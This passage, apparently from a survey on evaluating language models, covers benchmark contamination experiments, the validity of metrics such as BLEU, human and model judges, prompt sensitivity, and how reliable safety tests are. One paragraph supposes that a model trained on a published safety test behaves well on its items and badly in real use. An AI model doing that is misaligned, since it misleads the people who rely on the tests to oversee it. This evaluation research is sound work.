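Memorization can also be harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in accuracy between leaked and clean questions was small when a model could reason at length, and grew as they cut the reasoning short. The gap shrinks with reasoning because the model can work out answers it has not memorized. Their detector therefore compares a model's immediate answers to the original questions with its immediate answers to new questions that have the same structure but different numbers.

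That comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA)* (2024), point out that new variants of a question can be harder or easier than the original, which can exaggerate or hide the effect of a leak.

No single detector covers every kind of contamination, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. It recommends that auditors record the kind of leak they looked for, the access they had and how often the detector raises false alarms.

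### Estimated performance gain

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of contamination with the estimated performance gain, a model's score on a whole benchmark minus its score on the items not flagged as contaminated. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and a search flags 400 of them. If the model got 390 of the other 600 right, the gain is

700/1,000 − 390/600 = 70% − 65% = 5 percentage points.

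To check whether a gain could be due to chance, the team divided it by a standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results on individual items and N is the number of unflagged items. In this example σ is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, so the standard error is about 1.9 points and the gain is 2.7 times as large. A ratio that large would usually count as significant, but the team also chose the flagging threshold that maximized this ratio, and picking the best of many thresholds tends to exaggerate the gain.

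They applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models from 2023, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. The largest gain was 25 points, for the largest Llama model on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The same model gained 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test. No model gained significantly on COPA, SIQA or DM Contest. No search flagged any overlap with the training data in DM Contest, but up to about half of COPA and SIQA did overlap.

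These results partly support both sides. Earlier reports had found plenty of overlap but estimated that its effect on scores was close to zero or even negative. Overlap can be widespread and harmless, as Hupkes and her co-authors suspected, but they also concluded that developers had often underestimated its effect because their searches missed too much.

The estimated gain is a correlation, however, and does not prove that exposure caused the higher score. In the example, the model got 310 of the 400 flagged items right, or 77.5%. It may have memorized some of them, but flagged items may also be easier, for instance because they use common phrases or well-known facts. In that case the model might have scored 77.5% without ever seeing them, and the estimated gain would still be 5 points even though the leak had no effect. If the flagged items were unusually hard, the figure would understate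 the effect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest removing the flagged text and training the model again, which would be expensive.

### Experiments that control exposure

Other researchers have deliberately added test items to training data. For *Data Contamination* (ACL 2022), Magar and Schwartz split test sets in half at random and added one half, with labels, to BERT's pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and compared its accuracy on the two halves. When a small corpus contained 200 copies of each added item, accuracy on a five-way sentiment test was almost 40 points higher on the half included in pretraining.

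They also measured whether the pretrained model could fill in the planted labels before any fine-tuning. In a larger corpus with 100 copies, it was 15 points more accurate on items it had seen, but the benefit on the final task was less than one point. So evidence that a model remembers a benchmark does not show that its score is inflated.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on machine translation, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They first removed the test items already in their public training data, about 10% of the total, and then planted others in 42 different ways for each model size. They scored the translations with BLEU, a measure out of 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

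Planting test sentences in the training data together with their translations raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. Planting only the sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. To check whether the models had become better at translation in general, the team also tested them on the following year's test set, which had not been planted. Gains were up to 26 points larger on the planted set than on the later one.

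Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, obtained what looks like the opposite result. They planted questions from seven benchmarks and varied the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of other text. With about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that researchers once considered ideal, even a few copies had a large effect:

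| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

But many recent models train on ten or more times as much text per parameter, and then the effect can disappear. When Bordt and colleagues planted questions early and kept training the smallest model on new text for five times the standard amount, even 144 copies no longer made a difference. When they inserted four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about two points.

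Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each later step preserves a fraction (1 − γλ) of an earlier update's direct influence. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot even faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

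The large gains in translation and the forgetting in OLMo are compatible. Both teams found that exposure spread evenly through training has the strongest lasting effect, and Kocyigit and colleagues consider this the realistic case because developers shuffle their data. A benchmark copied across the web will keep appearing until the end of training, so the model has little time to forget it. One early copy in a very large dataset may well have no effect. Magar and Schwartz, by contrast, found that early exposure helped most and late exposure not at all. However, they fine-tuned a small BERT model afterward, and late exposure mattered more when they kept the learning rate constant.

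A newer study, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), tested exposure to answers during fine-tuning. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different random half of the tasks. For every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gains. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%, which is chance. Gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when the tasks had a different structure but the same answer.

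This is clear evidence of cause and effect, but the tasks were impossible without the leak. A capable model can solve many items on an ordinary benchmark without having seen them, so a leak has less room to raise its score.

None of these experiments covers a leading model of 2026 through all its stages of training, including the training that teaches it to reason. A developer could fill that gap by training two copies of such a model on the same data, except that only one copy's data would include a randomly chosen half of a benchmark. Anyone who builds a benchmark could run a much cheaper test by publishing a random half of the items and keeping the rest private. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so if a later model did clearly better on the public half, exposure would be the likely reason. This works only while the private half stays private, so nobody can send it to a company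 that might train on it.

Until someone runs such tests, a leak that adds a few points to a model's score is enough to cast doubt on the ranking of two models with similar scores. Leaks matter less for the strongest recent claims about mathematical ability, which involve problems that nobody had solved, so a model cannot have memorized the solutions. They remain a concern for safety tests, because a model trained on the items of a published test may learn to behave well on those items and still behave badly in the situations the test was meant to represent.

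## Scoring generated text: the GEM workshops and the validity of safety tests

Keeping test items secret is of little use if nobody can grade the answers reliably. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply can be right in many ways. Suppose the reference, a human translation of a sentence, is "The flight arrived late because of heavy snow." One system produces "A blizzard held up the plane", which is a fair paraphrase. Another produces "The flight arrived early because of heavy snow", which is wrong.

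BLEU, the usual metric for translation, compares runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. The wrong sentence shares 7 of its 8 single words with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 runs of four. That gives 0.5, or 50 points out of 100. The paraphrase shares only the word "the" and scores 0.

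### The GEM workshops

GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) began in 2021 with a benchmark paper by Gehrmann and colleagues. They complained that researchers were still testing new systems with well-established but flawed metrics, on datasets that were mostly in English and differed from paper to paper. Their benchmark combined 11 datasets for tasks such as summarization, text simplification and dialogue. They called it "living" because they planned to keep updating it. They wanted researchers to use it to test not only new models but also new metrics and new ways of collecting human ratings.

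The ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, lists five editions under *Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics (GEM)*. The first had 17 papers and the fifth, in San Diego in 2026, had 77. The 2025 edition in Vienna came with *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 250 million model predictions that researchers can analyze without paying to run the models again. Many papers in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Generation, Evaluation and Metrics (GEM²)* (2025) are about language models that grade other models' output.

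### Reference-based metrics

A formula such as BLEU takes very little compute and always gives the same text the same score. Its scores also seemed to match human judgments. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, the correlation between reference-based metrics and human ratings of the competing systems was generally above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), an ACL paper, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that a few unusually bad systems could account for much of that agreement. Almost any metric can tell a terrible translation system from a decent one, and with only 10 or 15 systems in a typical comparison, one terrible system can raise the correlation a great deal. To find such outliers, they calculated

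z = (s − median) / MAD,

where s is a system's human rating and MAD is 1.483 times the median distance of all ratings from their median. They dropped any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. For English–German, this removed 2 of 22 systems, and BLEU's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.81. A metric called YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so its apparent success came entirely from the outliers. Two newer metrics that use BERT to compare the output with the reference held up better, at 0.92 and 0.93.

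Researchers mostly use metrics to decide whether one system is better than another, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Most published work reported BLEU gains of one or two points, but human judges found a real improvement only about half the time for gains of that size. About a quarter of the pairs that were three to five points apart were still of similar quality. They wanted the field to replace BLEU with newer metrics, which made fewer mistakes, but they thought no automatic metric could replace human evaluation.

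### Human raters

Human raters are the obvious standard for scoring generated text because they understand paraphrases, but they also have to notice the differences that matter. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) reports a study in which untrained crowdworkers read stories, news articles and recipes and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, when it was GPT-3. Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at best, and the workers often gave contradictory reasons for their answers. The result is a good reason to distrust quick ratings of how natural a text sounds, especially for models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. People who can't identify machine-written text may still be able to tell whether a summary is accurate.

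Human ratings are also hard to reproduce. In the ReproNLP shared task, teams repeat published human evaluations to see whether they get the same result. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three fact-checking explanations for each of 40 inputs by how much they covered, and largely confirmed the original findings. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an evaluation of a tool that detects missing or added content in translations and also supported the main conclusions, though some ratings differed significantly. At the 2025 GEM workshop, Huidrom and Belz discuss two reproductions of the same evaluation that contradicted each other.

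Researchers managed to repeat those evaluations, but Belz and colleagues reported in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to reproduce and had enough information available. They also found serious flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected to reproduce.

Automatic scores can also be hard to reproduce. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a review of 34 reproduction studies in language processing, in which only 14% of the reproduced values exactly matched the originals. An exact match is a strict standard, since a small difference may not change a conclusion, but 59% of the reproduced values were worse than the originals.

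### Model judges

A model judge can recognize a paraphrase, needs no reference and costs far less than a panel of people. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), later an ACL 2025 paper, tests how good its grades are. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave 11 models the original instructions for human raters where these were available, and compared the models' ratings with the human ones.

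For yes/no and other categorical judgments, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters for safety. If people label 90% of replies as safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. For graded ratings the team used Spearman's ρ, which measures whether two sets of ratings put items in the same order.

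GPT-4o reached an average kappa of 0.28 and an average ρ of 0.50 across the datasets. The results varied widely between datasets, as this selection shows. The last column is an estimate of how well one human rater matches the group's combined ratings.

| Dataset | What people rated | Statistic | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
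| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| WMT 2020 | English–German translations | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Topical Chat | Quality of conversation | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did better than a typical individual rater on recipes but worse than chance on safety. Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the team replaced invalid answers with random ones. Random answers push kappa toward zero, so they wouldn't by themselves make it clearly negative. Individual human raters also agreed only weakly with their own group about what is safe (0.27), which makes matching the group's verdict a doubtful goal for a judge.

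Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, on graded ratings, the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, perhaps because non-experts rely more on surface features. The models agreed with people less about model-generated text, which is what most researchers want a judge to grade, than about human-written text. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

At the 2025 GEM workshop, Thakur and colleagues tested 13 judge models on answers from nine other models, in what they called a fairly sterile setup. Only the largest and best judges came reasonably close to human scoring, and even their scores differed from people's by up to five points. Judges tended to be lenient. Some smaller judges, and a simple check for whether the reply contained the reference answer, still gave a reasonable signal for ranking the nine models, even though their scores were inaccurate.

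All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so citing their failures as facts about current models would be the kind of underclaiming that Bowman criticized.

### What researchers use

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of evaluation practice, covering 14,171 papers from four conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and the smaller INLG) between 2020 and 2025. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from each paper, then analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation. In a check of 110 papers, the extraction agreed with human annotations 95% of the time on whether a paper used model judges and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation.

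About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics throughout the period. Model judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. That year they overtook human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a model judge, compared one with people.

Cost doesn't fully explain the gap. Of 433 papers that used both judges and human raters, 179 did not explicitly compare the two, although about three quarters of those 179 had measured at least one quality with both methods and so had the data for a comparison.

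Papers that used LLM judges were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and venue, so judges don't appear to be replacing human raters. In a subset of 70 papers that Yang and colleagues annotated by hand, judges matched people fairly well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. BLEU is still the most common metric in translation, six years after Mathur and colleagues called for it to be retired.

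### The wording of the prompt

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on how the tester phrases the question. DOVE measures this on multiple-choice tests, where grading is easy. Habba and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 78 sources and varied the instruction, the answer labels (such as A, B, C or Roman numerals), the punctuation between answers, the order of the answers, and whether the prompt included worked examples. This gives 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question.

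Scores often moved by more than ten percentage points, and the ranking of models changed too. Rewording the instruction alone made a difference of 8% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all the other choices. In the most extreme case, an OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ranged from 1% to 99%. That range probably exaggerates the effect of harmless rewording, because one of the orderings always puts the correct answer first. A model that tends to pick the first option would score very high on that ordering and very low on some others.

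Adding worked examples made scores vary less but did not eliminate the variation. A model also failed some questions in every version, which is much better evidence that it lacks an ability than one failure under one prompt.

The main experiments used small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. Even so, a single score from a single prompt doesn't show how much the score would vary with other prompts. Papers rarely report a range. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

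### What a safety score measures

Many safety tests grade free text. A tester sends a model a dangerous request, and a judge decides whether the model's reply is harmful. The percentage of replies judged harmful depends on the requests, the format of the answers and the judge, even if the model never trained on a published version of the test. Organizations also differ in how they let an attacker behave, how many attempts they allow and which judge they use, so two published rates may not be comparable.

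Sometimes test items don't measure the stated harm. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (ACL 2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four stereotyping benchmarks made up of paired sentences, for example one that expresses a stereotype about a group and another that names a different group. The benchmarks count a model as biased if it consistently treats the stereotyped version as more likely. But they often didn't make clear which stereotype they meant or why it was harmful. Some pairs differed in more than the group, so nobody could tell which difference had affected the model. Depending on the benchmark, between 0% and 58% of the tests were free of the problems the team identified. A low bias score on a flawed test is weak evidence of whether a model will demean anyone.

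A model's answers to a test of its values can depend on the test's format. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., ACL 2024) found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the four. Without this requirement, the models gave substantially different answers. Answers also changed with how the prompt forced a choice and with small changes in wording, and they differed again when the models could reply at length, as they would to a real user. So a forced answer is poor evidence of how a model will respond to people who ask it about politics.

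At the 2025 GEM workshop, Wachter and colleagues used a 105-item questionnaire and a statistical model that separates avoiding a question from taking a side. They found that off-the-shelf language models often avoided ideological questions, which led them to doubt earlier claims that such models were partisan. At the same workshop, Berrayana and colleagues ranked a set of models for bias with several widely used methods and got different rankings. A developer can therefore choose a method that makes its model look good.

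The judge can also introduce errors. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether irrelevant wording affected the verdicts of 11 judges on pairs of replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, child sexual abuse material, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Models usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe replies tend to appear together in the data. A judge could therefore match human labels by detecting apologies, much as the classifiers in the first section found contradictions by detecting the word "nobody".

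They first asked each judge to compare a reply with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the copy's share of wins minus the original's. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a judge unaffected by the apology scores 0. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R scored −49, so it tended to rate the apologetic version as less safe, while the larger Command R Plus scored close to 0.

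A more realistic test compared two different models and added apologies to all the replies from one of them. The apologies had a much smaller effect in this test, but still shifted the share of wins by up to 15 points. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the replies shifted it by up to 29 points. Making replies longer without changing their meaning had little effect, contrary to a common belief about model judges. Panels of several judges agreed better with people and were less easily influenced, but irrelevant wording still affected even the best panels.

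### Is agreement with people enough?

Most of this research validates a judge by comparing its grades with those of human raters, and some of it aims to make that comparison stricter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges on 1,994 samples, argues for measuring agreement as well as correlation. For example, a judge that grades every answer one point higher than people do correlates with them perfectly, even though it never gives the same grade.

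Others doubt that any comparison with human raters is enough. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking model judges against people for each task, but they acknowledge that a judge and its human raters may agree because they share a bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to question whether model judges are a sound substitute for human judgment. On this view, a safety score has to predict how a model will behave when people use it.

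High agreement can indeed hide a large error when harm is rare. Imagine a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time, and a judge that catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of harmless replies. The judge is right about 98% of the time, yet it reports a harm rate of

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%.

The same judge reports 2.4% for a second model that is harmful half as often, so the twofold difference almost disappears from the reported rates. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models, a developer can estimate its error rates from a human-labeled sample and correct the results. The correction fails if one model apologizes more than the other and apologies affect the judge's ratings.

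Agreement between the judge and human raters is probably enough to support a claim about how texts strike people, such as whether readers find a summary fluent, if the raters are careful and irrelevant changes don't affect the judge's scores. Agreement on test items can't confirm that a model is safe to release, because that claim is a prediction about how the model will behave.

Developers could test how much this matters in practice. Before releasing several models, they would score each one with a range of safety tests and judges. After release, experts who did not know the scores would label random samples of real conversations. If the judges that agreed most with people also best predicted how often each model caused harm, agreement would be a reasonable shortcut for validating safety tests. If not, the field would have to validate the tests against real conversations.

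The experiment would work best for fairly common harms. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The companies that run the models hold the conversations, so outside researchers would need their help and a way to protect users' privacy.
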